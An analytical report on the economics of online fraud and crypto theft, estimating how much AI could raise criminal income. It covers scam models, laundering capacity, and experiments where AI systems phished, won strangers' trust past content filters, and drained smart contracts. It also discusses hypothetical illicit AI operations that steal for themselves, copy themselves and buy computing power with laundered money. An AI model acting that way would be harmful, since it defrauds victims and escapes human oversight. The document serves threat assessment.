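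The formula also explains the puzzle in Herley's title. In a catalogue of scam emails offering a share of a fortune, 51% mentioned Nigeria and another 34% mentioned other West African countries, although the scam is so well known that mentioning Nigeria puts most readers off. Herley argued that scammers benefit from this because emails cost almost nothing to send, but each reply starts a correspondence that takes up the scammer's time. An absurd story keeps sceptics from replying, which leaves the most gullible. If he is right, scammers who use AI to answer replies have less need for absurd stories, and their first messages should become more believable.

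Small criminals can also go bankrupt using a strategy that is profitable on average. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 succeeds and each costs $20. A criminal with $10,000 can afford 500 attempts and has about a 60% chance of running out of money before finding a victim. At 20 cents per attempt, the same criminal can afford 50,000 attempts and should find about 50 victims.

Scammers also need many past victims to learn how to recognize likely ones, and Herley doubted that they could find enough when victims are rare. He added that criminals are unlikely to share their records because they compete. A single AI operation that held millions of conversations could pool the results and learn faster than many separate scammers.

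Crowding can reverse much of this gain. In one of Herley's examples, a criminal successfully scams 8.18% of a population when one person in ten is viable, but only 0.34% when one in 100 is. A tenfold drop in potential victims cuts actual victims 24-fold because there are fewer viable people and the criminal can profitably pursue only a smaller share of them. If several AI operations exhaust or alert the same population, each could lose much of what it gained from cheap attempts.

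### Choke points in payment

A choke point is a step that a crime needs and that only a few people or firms can provide. Spam that advertises pills, fake watches and pirated software needs somewhere to host its shops, a web address for each one and a bank to accept customers' card payments. A 2011 study led by computer scientists at the University of California, San Diego, traced all of these steps. The researchers tried to place 120 orders. Banks authorised 76, and only 13 banks were behind them. Three banks handled payment for over 95% of the goods advertised in the spam the team collected.

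Spammers could replace everything else cheaply, including servers, and new web addresses cost under $1 each. A new account for accepting card payments took at least five days to open, and often weeks. When the team kept ordering for another four months, many sellers had changed banks, but only one of the banks was new to the list. The researchers suggested that American card issuers could cut off most of the trade by refusing payments to a short list of banks. A later two-year study of 40 sales programmes reported that a focused campaign against sellers' bank accounts had devastated card sales of counterfeit software. Less careful campaigns against online pharmacies did less damage, although some programmes closed.

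Thieves who steal bank passwords face a different bottleneck, the need for money mules. In the United States, Regulation E requires banks to reimburse consumers whose passwords are stolen, and banks can reverse transfers made with those passwords. *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) explains how thieves get around this by using mules, people who accept a transfer and pass the money on, often without knowing that they are helping a thief. The thief transfers money from the victim's account to the mule's, and the mule sends it on by a method that nobody can reverse. When the bank cancels the first transfer, the mule has to repay money that is already gone, so the thief ends up with the mule's money rather than the victim's.

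Florêncio and Herley's *Phishing and Money Mules* argues that the bottleneck in online fraud is recruiting mules rather than stealing passwords. If thieves hold passwords to accounts worth $100 million but have mules who can move only $5 million, stealing more passwords does not increase their income. Asking prices on underground markets are consistent with this. According to *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver*, sellers asked between 50 cents and $12 for a stolen card number with its security code, while people who turned stolen accounts into cash charged 8% to 50% of the total value. These prices are weak evidence, though, because many of the sellers were cheats.

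According to *On Money Mules and Credential Theft* (jabenninghoff, 2012), the journalist Brian Krebs objected that the main victims of bank password theft are small and mid-sized businesses, which have to bear the losses themselves. This weakens the claim that mules lose the money. It weakens the claim about the bottleneck less, since a thief who robs a business still has to move the money somewhere the bank can't reach.

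Cheap automated labour does little to relieve these choke points. AI could write better adverts to recruit mules and talk to more recruits at once. But each mule account needs a real person, or a false identity good enough to pass a bank's checks, and a mule who has had to repay a stolen transfer is unlikely to accept another. If AI increased the supply of stolen passwords but not of mules, passwords would become cheaper, mules could charge more, and the people who move money would get most of the gain.

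Cryptocurrency eases the bottleneck in moving stolen money more than AI labour does, because no bank stands between the victim and the thief. The thief still needs launderers to turn the coins into ordinary money, so the bottleneck moves to that later step. Florêncio and Herley's argument doesn't establish how much launderers can handle or how quickly their numbers could grow.

### Trust and the size of criminal firms

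Criminals can't sue each other, and this affects how they organise. Stolen goods on the underground markets that Herley and Florêncio studied were often worthless, and buyers called the sellers who cheated them "rippers". Herley and Florêncio compared the risk of being cheated to a tax on every purchase. In their example, a stolen card number sells for $3.50 and would bring the buyer $35 if genuine. A buyer who wants to double the money needs an average of $7 per card, which requires only one card in five to be genuine. At that rate, honest sellers get $700 from 1,000 sales and rippers get $2,800.

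Criminals can avoid this tax by dealing repeatedly with the same partners, or by forming a gang that handles every step itself. The market therefore divides into gangs, which probably make most of the profit, and newcomers and loners who trade with strangers. A gang that both stole and used the card numbers could keep the whole $35, while an honest seller got $3.50.

The threat of arrest works against this growth. Reuter (1983), in *Organization of Illegal Markets*, argued that police intervention and the lack of enforceable contracts keep illegal businesses small and short-lived. Each new employee is a possible informer, and police can seize whatever the business owns. In *Disorganized Crime*, Reuter tested the idea on bookmaking, illegal lotteries and loansharking, using police files, confiscated records, and interviews with police, prosecutors and informants. He found many small firms,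 a lot of them barely profitable, although the Mafia was commonly believed to control these markets through violence and political connections. He concluded that suppressing competitors was not worth the expense. Paoli, in *The paradoxes of organized crime*, likewise argued that illegal markets have no built-in tendency to produce large criminal enterprises.

Ransomware gangs face both pressures. They rely on affiliates to extend their reach without a large staff, but the affiliates have no protection if the core group cheats them, as BlackCat did.

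State protection removes much of the danger from police. North Korea's hackers don't fear arrest at home, and the government can punish any who keep the money. But TraderTraitor's small size suggests that protection has helped the group become skilled and patient more than it has helped it grow.

Scam compounds avoid Reuter's limit in a different way: their bosses use force where a legal firm would rely on contracts. That works only where the local police don't interfere, and the arrest of the Prince Group's chairman suggests that such tolerance can end.

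Cheap automated labour loosens this limit inside a criminal organisation. AI agents don't need a share of the money and can't take plea bargains. Operators could get the advantages of a large gang, including control of every step, while few people knew enough to inform on them. But the agents would leave records on servers that police can seize, and if they all run on one company's model, that company may be able to shut them down together.

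The limit on criminal income remains wherever the operation has to deal with outsiders. A launderer who can cheat a human gang can also cheat an AI system, because neither the gang nor the AI system can go to court. Reuter's theory concerns people who weigh their pay against the risk of prison, so it doesn't cover an AI system that steals for itself, or one that works for a criminal but has its own aims. The second kind could become a new kind of ripper, cheating the criminal it works for.

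### How victims, insurers and police respond

Herley and Florêncio's phishing model represents victims' reactions with a number, *m*. The researchers wrote that its exact value hardly affects the analysis. It doesn't change the shape of the revenue curve, but it does change the height. If each stolen dollar leads victims to put four more dollars out of reach, *m* is 5, and the most phishers can take year after year is a fifth of what it would be if nobody reacted.

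The model leaves out insurers and police, whose reactions often depend on the size of a loss. An insurer that has paid for a large theft can raise premiums or require better security. Police concentrate on the gangs that do the most damage, as they did with LockBit. The size of a theft may also affect how hard companies try to block the money, which could be one reason they froze a far larger share of the money stolen from Binance than from Bybit.

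An illicit AI operation could try to avoid provoking a response by taking small sums from many people. To collect $1 billion at $2,000 each, it would need 500,000 victims. If they were all American and 10% to 14% of them reported the crime, the FBI would get 50,000 to 70,000 extra complaints, equal to 11% to 15% of the fraud complaints it received in 2025. Officials would notice an increase of that size in the yearly totals, but they would find it much harder to work out that one operation was behind it. Cheap labour raises the limit on criminal income in this case, because a human gang could seldom afford to pursue so many people for so little.

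Defenders can use cheap labour as well. Herley suggested flooding scammers with decoys, which are people or programs that pose as promising victims and never pay. In the earlier example, a scammer who spends $20 per attempt makes $4,600 from every million people, and about 230 convincing decoys would wipe out that profit. At 20 cents per attempt, the profit is $127,200 and wiping it out would take about 640,000 decoys, which AI could also run. If each decoy costs the defender as much as it costs the scammer, defenders would spend $127,200, which is still less than the $163,600 or more that victims would lose. The outcome depends on whether scammers learn to spot decoys faster than defenders learn to disguise them, which can't be determined from Herley's model.

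Crowding and victims' reactions limit what criminals can take year after year, but they don't cap a single theft that is over before anyone responds. This matters most for the largest thefts. At Binance, the freezes came too late to reduce the gross takings. A faster attacker, human or AI, would gain most against victims who keep large sums where a few compromised accounts can move them. Exchanges can respond before the next attempt by keeping less money within reach, but these models don't predict how many will.

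## How much stolen money can be laundered and spent

Companies froze less than half of what left Binance in October 2026, and the thieves still have to make the rest spendable. The public ledger records the history of stolen coins, so a buyer can often see where they came from. Launderers hide that history or find buyers who will overlook it for a discount. If launderers can handle only a limited amount at a time, a thief who steals ten times as much may end up with little more to spend.

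### What launderers handled in 2025

In January 2026 Chainalysis estimated that launderers received at least $82 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, up from $10 billion in 2020 (Howcroft 2026, *Criminals used crypto to launder $82 billion in dirty money*). Chinese-language networks handled $16.1 billion of it, or about $44 million a day, through nearly 1,800 wallets.

Tom Keatinge of RUSI, a British defence research institute, attributes the networks' growth to China's limits on taking money out of the country. Wealthy people evading the limits need money abroad, and criminals abroad have money to launder, so one launderer can serve both. If he is right, the networks' capacity depends partly on how much money people want to move out of China.

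Chainalysis traced these payments to launderers the same way it traces ransoms. It sorted the Chinese-language networks' services into six kinds, partly by reading their adverts. These include people who rent out their bank accounts, informal currency dealers and gambling operators. In a footnote to the chapter, which Asia Times republished, Chainalysis calls the total a lower bound because it covers only services the firm has identified. The total also leaves out "guarantee" platforms, which are online marketplaces that carry launderers' adverts and hold payments in trust until a deal is done.

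In *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report*, Chainalysis raised its figure for all illicit cryptocurrency in 2023 to $46.1 billion, from the $24.2 billion it had published a year earlier. Much of the increase came from newly identified criminal groups of several kinds, including vendors who traded through a guarantee platform called Huione.

The method can also count the same money twice, since a dollar that passes through two services may enter the total at each. Chainalysis describes brokers who rent accounts and send money on to other launderers, and gambling insiders who pay their winnings into two other kinds of service before sending money back to the gambling platforms. Chainalysis doesn't say whether it subtracts these transfers. If the average dollar went through two of the six kinds of service, the $16.1 billion total would fall to about $8 billion with each dollar counted once.

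TRM Labs puts the Chinese networks' volume at over $100 billion. That is more than six times Chainalysis's figure for the same networks, and more than Chainalysis's total for all launderers worldwide. The Senate Banking Committee's *National security advisory open source reporting on risks posed by digital assets* quotes both firms' figures for the networks. Missed addresses alone can't explain so wide a gap, so the firms must be counting different things. Any argument about laundering capacity therefore has to allow for a sixfold uncertainty.

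Even $82 billion, one of the lower figures, is about 24 times what Chainalysis counted as stolen from cryptocurrency holders in 2025, because launderers also serve fraudsters, drug traffickers and others. They have plenty of legitimate transactions to hide among, too. TRM Labs calculated that illicit activity made up 1.2% of the blockchain volume it could attribute that year.

### Forty-five days after a large theft

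After a major theft, North Korea's hackers favour Chinese-language services with a laundering cycle of about 45 days, according to Chainalysis's research in The Defiant's *DPRK Hackers Avoid DeFi Lending Even as On-Chain Laundering Scales*. The Bybit theft of 21 February 2025 shows how much of the money investigators could still follow during and after that period. Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive, published running totals:

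| Date | Days since the theft | Traceable | "Gone dark" | Frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March 2025 | 11 | 77% | 20% | 3% |
| 20 March 2025 | 27 | 88.87% | 7.59% | 3.54% |
| 21 April 2025 | 59 | 68.57% | 27.59% | 3.84% |

The first and last rows come from ForkLog, and the middle one from Digital Money Box's *Bybit*. By 4 March the thieves had converted 83% of the stolen ether (the currency of the Ethereum blockchain) into bitcoin.

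Money that has "gone dark" has moved where investigators can't follow it, for instance through a mixer, which pools many people's coins so that outsiders can't match deposits to withdrawals. The share of the stolen Bybit money that had gone dark fell from 20% to under 8% in March, so investigators must have picked up some trails again or changed how they classified the money. The share then rose sharply. The Defiant's *Over 60% of Assets Stolen in Bybit’s $1.5 Billion Hack* reports the highest figure, over 60% or more than $868 million, which comes from the website where Bybit offers rewards for tracing the funds.

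None of these figures measures how much the thieves spent. Untraceable coins can remain unsold, and traceable coins may already belong to a buyer who paid cash for them. The frozen share is the most reliable figure, and it barely changed.

Laundering of the Binance money seems to have started more slowly. About three weeks after the theft, The Block's *Binance hack laundering ramps up as $149 million in bitcoin mixed* (2026) reported Elliptic's finding that the thieves had mixed at least $149 million in bitcoin, roughly 90% of it in the last four days. They hadn't moved the 18,720 bitcoin they took directly from Binance. Later in November the mixed total reached at least $247 million, according to UA.News' *Elliptic detects $247 mln movement after Binance hack*. By 27 November launderers were getting closer to cashing out some of the money, according to Howcroft. If the 45-day pattern held,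 the cycle would end around 13 December.

The pattern may not hold for such a large sum. Elliptic counted about $2.35 billion in wallets linked to the theft on 20 November. Selling that much in 45 days would mean selling $52 million a day. That is more than the Chinese-language networks handled per day in 2025 by Chainalysis's count, but only about a fifth of what they handled by TRM's. Even at the rate of their four busiest days, roughly $34 million a day, the thieves would need about ten weeks to mix $2.35 billion.

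But laundering capacity can grow. Dealers who openly sell tainted coins processed their first $1 billion within 236 days of the first payment Chainalysis could find, while informal currency dealers took 1,136 days to reach the same total. After a large theft, the thieves are therefore more likely to wait longer for buyers than to be left with coins nobody will ever buy.

### What laundering costs

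Prices are harder to find than volumes, but the Binance theft produced some unusually exact ones.

| Step | Sum moved | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping stablecoins for ether in the first 20 minutes | $325 million | $40 million, or 12% |
| Moving funds held on the Tron blockchain, over two days | $242 million | about $22 million, or 9% |
| Selling openly tainted coins to a buyer | not given | sometimes 10–20% |

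Chainalysis calculated the cost of the first swap, according to Head Topics' *North Korea Linked to Crypto Theft of About $6.4 Billion, Chainalysis Says*. An independent analyst known as SomaXBT calculated the cost of the second, according to The Block's *North Korean hackers launder $242 million of Binance loot via Tron* (2026). The second figure includes changes in market prices as well as fees. The discount on tainted coins comes from Chainalysis's study of the Chinese-language networks.

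These costs can add up because they fall on different steps. If stolen money loses 12% in a hurried swap and then 10–20% of the remainder when a buyer takes it, 70–79% of its original value is left.

The hurried swap was still worth it for the thieves. Paying 12% makes sense whenever the chance of losing the whole sum to a freeze is above 12%, and by Elliptic's figures, issuers stopped about three quarters of the stolen stablecoins before the thieves could exchange them.

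It is less clear whether the price rises with the sum. A large, fast sale lowers the price the seller gets, which would explain why selling $325 million in 20 minutes cost more than selling $242 million over two days. But the two sales involved different assets, so they are a weak test. Some charges don't grow with the sum. One Chinese-language vendor adds 30,000 yuan (about $4,220) for a long-distance trip, which would be a large part of a $20,000 job but almost nothing on a $10 million one.

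Enforcement should raise the price of laundering, since the discount pays the buyer of stolen money for the risk of prosecution or seizure. Nobody seems to have published prices from before and after a crackdown, so the size of the increase is unclear. The one relevant case suggests it is small. After the messaging service Telegram removed some of Huione's accounts, the vendors who had used Huione kept advertising on other platforms, and Chainalysis saw no interruption in their business.

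### From gross takings to net proceeds

Some stablecoin issuers can take tokens back as well as freeze them. BitGo, which issues the stablecoin USD1, moved $27.8 million out of the thieves' wallet without their consent and sent it to Binance, as Jeong reported in *Binance claws back first slice of $6.3 billion it lost*. This was the first stolen money Binance recovered, about 1% of the frozen total.

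An exchange can block coins in its customers' accounts. A few blockchains have a committee that can freeze funds, and the one that oversees Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, froze some of the Binance money. Bitcoin and ether have no issuer that could freeze them, and TRM Labs reported on 30 October that everything the thieves still held was in assets without an issuer. The Abu Dhabi court's freezing order cannot stop transfers from wallets the thieves control. Most further freezes will therefore have to wait until the thieves move the coins to an exchange or swap them for a stablecoin.

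Elliptic's and Bybit's figures allow a rough calculation of net proceeds, assuming that buyers demand a 10–20% discount on everything left after the freezes:

| | Binance, 2026 | Bybit, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Gross takings | $6.43 billion | $1.4 billion |
| Frozen | $2.85 billion | $0.05 billion |
| Left after freezes | $3.58 billion | $1.35 billion |
| Net proceeds after the discount | $2.9–3.2 billion | $1.1–1.2 billion |
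| Share of gross takings | 45–50% | 77–87% |

The Binance thieves stole 4.6 times as much as the Bybit thieves, but on these assumptions they would keep only about 2.7 times as much. The record for the amount thieves keep has therefore risen much less than the record for the amount stolen.

The calculation values the coins at the time of each theft, which makes the Binance thieves look more successful than they were. Of the $3.58 billion that nobody froze, Elliptic could find $2.35 billion in linked wallets on 20 November, a gap of $1.23 billion. The gap had been $470 million on 6 November, and The Block could not tell whether falling prices or cashing out explained it.

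Falling prices probably explain much of that gap. The bitcoin stolen directly from Binance was worth about $79,000 a coin at the time, and the coins that the thieves mixed by 20 November were worth about $64,500 each, or 18% less. If the thieves' other assets fell by the same percentage, price changes account for about $660 million of the gap. Trading costs and coins that Elliptic lost track of during mixing could explain much of the rest.

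At a 10–20% discount, the $2.35 billion would bring in $1.9–2.1 billion, or about 30% of gross takings. This estimate is too low if the thieves still control some of the missing coins, and too high if exchanges freeze more of them. Price changes can also raise or lower the proceeds while thieves wait for launderers.

### What software can't supply

The early steps of laundering would be easy for an illicit AI operation because ordinary automation already handles them. Elliptic has counted more than 27,000 wallets and around 90,000 transactions in the Binance laundering. Chainalysis found that dealers in tainted coins, who rely heavily on automation, cleared very large transactions in an average of 1.6 minutes at the end of 2025, so an AI system could add little useful speed.

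The later steps still depend on money mules, and recruitment adverts warn them that they bear all the legal consequences if the authorities step in. Mules often process payments by hand, so the timing is much less regular than in the automated services. Elliptic also noticed that the mixing of the Binance coins had become concentrated in particular hours of the day, which may mean that the thieves were handing the money to launderers in China. Software can't hand over cash, so an AI operation would have to pay such people, as human criminals do.

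Business email compromise, the crime in METR's revenue estimate, usually ends in a bank transfer, so an AI operation would need a usable bank account to receive the money before laundering it. It would not need one if the victim paid in cryptocurrency.

How much the need to cash out limits an AI operation depends on what it wants to buy. A government buying imported weapons parts or a gang boss buying a house usually needs ordinary money, but criminal markets already take cryptocurrency. Initial access brokers charged an average of $439 in early 2026, so $1 million would buy entry to more than 2,000 networks without going through a bank. An illicit AI operation could therefore reinvest its takings in more crime without cashing out.

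Computing power is the purchase that matters most in the scenarios where an AI copies itself. If the AI operation paid for it in cryptocurrency, the seller would have to exchange the coins for ordinary money to pay for electricity and chips. A seller who knew the coins were stolen would probably want a discount like the one other buyers of stolen coins get. Even an unknowing seller has a reason to check where coins come from before accepting them, because an exchange could block the payment. The AI operation would therefore still have to hide the coins' history. At most it would save the 10–20% lost in the final exchange into ordinary money, or $10–20 million on a purchase of $100 million.

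An AI system that buys computing power with stolen money also takes a risk that North Korea doesn't face when it leaves stolen bitcoin untouched for weeks. The payment links the stolen money to a company with machines at a known place. If investigators trace the coins to that company, they can ask it to turn the machines off, and the AI system would lose both the computing power and the money it spent.

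## Experiments on AI systems that defraud and steal

Since 2024, researchers have tested AI systems on several ways of taking money: tempting people to click on a link, winning a stranger's trust over a week of messages, talking people into giving money away, and draining programs that hold cryptocurrency. The researchers could not let an AI rob real victims, so they replaced the theft with something harmless. How far each result applies to criminal income depends largely on that substitute.

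### Targeted phishing

Spear phishers use facts about a particular person, such as a recent project, which works better than sending everybody the same message but takes longer. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether AI could do this extra work. The researchers' tool searched the web for each target, wrote a profile, then composed and sent an email without human help. The researchers emailed 101 people, recruited mainly through universities, and counted how many clicked on the link.

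The click rate was 54% for the AI's emails, 54% for an email by human experts, 56% when a person checked the AI's work first, and 12% for ordinary spam, which the team had edited until email programs let it through. Each group had only about 25 people, so the true rates for AI and experts could easily differ by 20 points. The experts wrote one general email for their whole group, an invitation to join a research project, while the AI wrote a separate one for each person. The test therefore didn't compare the AI with a person who had researched every target.

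This experiment is most relevant to the cost of picking victims. Researching and writing by hand took about 34 minutes per target in a trial of four, which costs about $20 at the average American wage. The AI did the same work for about four cents. The cost per attempt therefore fell several hundredfold, more than in the worked example of Herley's formula.

Heiding and colleagues estimated that AI could make phishing up to 50 times as profitable per hour of a person's time. The table uses their inputs to break down this estimate for the one case in which the human expert made a profit. That case assumes Russian wages, a payoff of $136 per successful theft, and a theft from 7.9% of the people who click.

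| | Human expert | AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| Share of recipients who clicked | 54% | 54% |
| Cost per email | $2.74 | $0.14 |
| Average income per email | $5.82 | $5.78 |
| Profit per email | $3.08 | $5.64 |
| Emails per hour of a person's time | 2 | 60 |
| Profit per hour of a person's time | $6 | $339 |

If the criminal's time is scarce, AI raises profit more than fiftyfold. If victims are scarce, because criminals already reach everyone worth reaching, profit per email matters more, and AI less than doubles it. AI also makes more people worth targeting. If only 2.35% of clicks lead to a theft, a human expert loses about $1 on each email, while AI still makes $1.58.

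The table probably overstates the expert's cost. It counts 30 minutes of work for every recipient, but the expert email in the test went to about 25 people, which is little more than a minute each. The AI's 14 cents already include a minute of a person's time. Human-written emails to people who share an interest were therefore already cheap before AI. AI's advantage depends on mixed audiences, for whom no single message works. Heiding and colleagues expect general emails to do worse with such audiences, but they didn't test this.

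The experiment measured only clicks, so the results after a click are assumed. The 2.35% and 7.9% rates come from legitimate online marketing, and the $136 is an industry estimate. The participants had agreed to receive marketing emails and had told the researchers where they worked or studied, which made the AI's research easier. Building the tool took an estimated 260 hours, worth about $16,000. To earn that back, a criminal would need to email about 10,200 people at the 2.35% rate, or about 54,000 at 0.6%, the lowest rate the researchers considered.

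The models were also from 2024. Defenders can use such models too. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 97% of 363 phishing emails and raised no false alarms on 18 legitimate ones. But with only 18 legitimate emails, a filter that wrongly blocked one in ten would still raise no false alarms about 15% of the time.

### A week of messages from a stranger

Romance and investment scams need far more conversation than phishing. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam operations, most of them low-level workers who had been trafficked there. These workers handle the first two stages of a scam, in which they find likely victims and win their trust. Senior staff then take over and persuade the victims to invest.

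In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked on the first two stages, mostly by sending scripted text messages. The other 13% were managers, closers, launderers and technicians. If AI did all the messaging, about 40 jobs would remain. Income could then grow only until those 40 people had as many victims as they could handle, unless their bosses also let AI close the deals. The insiders consistently described the closing stage as too important to risk.

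To test the trust-building stage, Gressel and colleagues asked 22 people to chat on WhatsApp with two strangers for a week, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. The participants believed that both were human, but one was an AI agent running mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with software that split up its messages, added typing errors and delayed its replies. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app.

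Of the 22 participants, 46% installed the app the AI suggested and 18% installed the one the human suggested. They also reported trusting the AI more (p < 0.01) and sent it 70% to 80% of their messages. When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 correctly identified it. Some had suspected during the week that they were talking to an AI but accepted its denials.

The trust result is more convincing than the app result. Ten people installed the app the AI recommended and four installed the one the human partners recommended, a difference of only six people. The apps were also different, a productivity tool from the AI and a puzzle from the human partners, so some participants may have preferred the productivity tool. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training who chatted as part of their normal jobs. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge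 that experienced scammers, working under threat, would probably do better.

Asking someone to install a free app is also a much smaller request than asking them to transfer their savings. Because participants had to chat every day, the trial couldn't measure how many strangers would have stopped replying, and those people account for most of a scammer's wasted effort. The trial is still relevant to how trust and staffing limit criminal firms, since a gang that needs 40 people instead of 300 has fewer possible informers. Price was still holding gangs back from using AI in 2025, when insiders said trafficked workers cost less than paying for AI by the message.

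AI companies would find it hard to spot this kind of misuse from the messages alone. Gressel and colleagues ran 250 invented romance-scam conversations through three commercial content filters. The filters correctly identified none of them, and the few messages they flagged were innocent remarks. One of the three, Meta's Llama Guard 3, caught 97.6% of invented tax scams, which contain threats it can flag, unlike a friendly chat about someone's day.

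### Fundraising with real money

Clicking on a link or installing an app cost people nothing at the time, but *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how much money people gave away. In this online study, 2,888 people each received a £1 bonus and, after a text chat, could donate any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Some chatted with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026. Others chatted with one of 18 professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for seven years. A third group chatted with an AI about something unrelated.

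Compared with the unrelated chat, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. The AI's effect was more than three times as large, but this ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' figure could plausibly be from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The 14.7 pence difference between the AI and the canvassers is more reliable, with a 95% confidence interval from 11.3 to 18.1. The share of people who gave was 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, and those who gave donated 12.9 pence more on average.

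Scammers would gain in the same two ways, through more victims and larger payments. Herley's formula takes both as given, so this experiment helps to fill a gap in the economic theory. It also used a much newer model than the phishing and romance trials did. But the participants were spending a pound they had just received, on a charity most of them would have recognised. The canvassing firm raised about £36 per donor over the seven years, while a scammer wants thousands of pounds from each victim.

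Hackenburg and colleagues also ran three experiments on political opinions that help explain why the AI did so well. The AI was more persuasive than every group of people they tested, including debating champions who had prepared for weeks. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the champions took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its advantage over coached champions disappeared. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion well whether or not the claims were true, and people could hardly tell which partners were making things up.

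An AI running a romance scam has to pass as human, so it can't send 300 words a second and would lose its advantage over the best human persuaders. The slowed AI still shifted opinions by nearly 10 points on a 100-point scale, about as far as the coached debating champions did, while randomly chosen members of the public shifted them by 4.7 points. Scam compounds don't employ debating champions, so the AI might still be about twice as persuasive as an ordinary scam worker. This is a rough guess, because the figures come from different experiments and concern opinions rather than payments.

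The persuasion also wore off. About four and a half months later, the same people received another £1, and neither the AI chat nor the canvasser chat had a detectable effect on what they gave. This doesn't hinder a thief who needs only one payment, but a scammer who wants several has to keep the conversation going. Hackenburg and colleagues add that an AI still has to reach its targets, and that platforms may tighten identity checks as AI improves. Their participants had signed up to talk to a stranger, unlike people who receive an unexpected message.

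### Stealing from smart contracts

Some theft exploits mistakes in code instead of persuading people. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that can hold cryptocurrency and pay it out according to its code. The code is usually public, and a mistake in it may let a stranger withdraw the money. Researchers can measure how much an attack would steal by running it on a private copy of the blockchain.

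In work Anthropic published in December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues used this method to put dollar values on AI attacks. They began with 405 contracts that thieves had robbed between 2020 and 2025. Old thefts may appear in a model's training data, so they separately counted the contracts robbed after the models' training data ended. They then ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws.

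| Contracts | Number | Share the AI robbed | Simulated takings | Average per contract tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All past thefts, 2020–2025 | 405 | 51% | $550.1 million | $1.4 million |
| Thefts after the models' training data ended | 34 (calculated) | 56% | $4.6 million | $135,000 |
| Recent contracts with no known flaw | 2,849 | 0.07% | $3,694 | $1.30 |

The amount taken per contract falls about a millionfold from the first row to the last. The last row is closest to what a thief faces, because the first two include only contracts that someone had already found a way to steal from. Those two rows show how well AI can exploit a flaw when there is one, but leave out the cost of searching contracts that have none.

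That search cost nearly as much as it brought in. GPT-5 scanned all 2,849 contracts for $3,476, or $1.22 each, and found two flaws worth $3,694 together. The profit was $218, or $109 per flaw. A thief who had to sell the coins at a 10% discount, the low end of what buyers of openly tainted coins have demanded, would lose about $150. Other people also got to both contracts: a well-meaning hacker rescued the money from the first, and a real thief drained about $1,000 from the second four days after the AI found the flaw. This is a small example of the crowding in the phishing model.

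Cheaper attempts would increase profits on these contracts, but perhaps not by much. Xiao and colleagues found that the amount of computation needed for a successful attack fell by about 70% over four generations of Claude. But even if scanning the 2,849 contracts had cost nothing, the thief would have made only $3,694. Scanning smaller contracts would also add little, because the money is concentrated in a few large ones. Xiao and colleagues left out about 20,700 otherwise similar contracts because each had less than $1,000 available for trading. If flaws were equally common in those, about 14 would be vulnerable, and together they would yield less than about $15,000.

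#### The 1.3-month doubling

Simulated takings on the contracts robbed in 2025 rose from about $5,000 to $4.6 million in a year, doubling roughly every 1.3 months. Two contracts account for 92% of the final sum. Without them, the total would have risen from $5,000 to about $370,000, doubling about every two months. That is still fast, but the trend depends heavily on whether a model happened to exploit those two contracts. On one of them, Claude Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million and GPT-5 took $1.12 million by exploiting the same flaw. Opus took more because it went on to attack every pool of money that shared the flaw.

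Takings depended mainly on how much money a contract held and had almost no relation to the complexity of its code. The money held in contracts is a structural limit that better models can approach but not raise, and Xiao and colleagues expect the doubling to level off.

The $4.6 million is also about 0.1% of the $3.4 billion in stolen cryptocurrency that Chainalysis counted for 2025. The share is this small partly because the benchmark leaves out thefts that relied on deceiving people or stealing their keys, such as the October 2026 theft from Binance. Measuring AI's contribution to such thefts would require a test that combined deception with hacking inside a company's network.

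An earlier study, *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation* (Gervais and Zhou, 2025), presented a system called A1 that robbed 17 of 27 test contracts in simulation. The study estimated that an attacker breaks even on flaws worth about $6,000, while someone who looks for flaws in order to fix them needs flaws worth about $60,000. The gap makes sense if the reward for reporting a flaw is around a tenth of the money at risk. Both flaws that GPT-5 found were worth less than $6,000. An attacker's chances also fall the longer a flaw takes to find, since someone else may find it first.

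#### Tests with 2026 models

Newer tests give conflicting results on how well AI can carry out these attacks. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes a benchmark the company built with Paradigm, a cryptocurrency investment firm. GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, drained the target contracts in 71.0% of cases, compared with 33.3% for GPT-5, which came out just over six months earlier.

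That score covers only 24 flaws, according to Cantina's *EVMbench is a line in the sand for onchain security*, so each one moves it by about four points. OpenZeppelin (2026), a security company, reviewed the data and found at least four flaws labelled "high severity" that nobody could exploit in practice. Most of the flaws come from public contests to find mistakes in code. OpenAI accepts that the most widely used contracts receive more scrutiny and may be harder to rob.

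*Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) set a harder test, using 22 real thefts that happened after every tested model had been released, so no model could have learned about them in training. Each attempt ran on a copy of the blockchain as it stood just before the theft. Five combinations of model and software attempted all 22 thefts, and none of the 110 attempts made a profit. The best system identified 65% of the flaws when asked only to find them, so most of the difficulty lay in turning a known flaw into money.

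This seems to contradict Xiao and colleagues, whose best model robbed 13 of 20 contracts from after its training data ended. Models may have seen descriptions of the thefts anyway, which could explain some of that success, but the conditions also differed greatly. Xiao and colleagues counted the best of eight tries, gave the AI the contract's balances, and supplied software that found the best way to trade stolen tokens. Their AI also began each attack with a million coins of the blockchain's own currency, worth at least hundreds of millions of dollars. Real thieves can sometimes borrow large sums for a single transaction, but they have to arrange the loan. Peng and colleagues made the AI gather the information and prepare the tokens itself.

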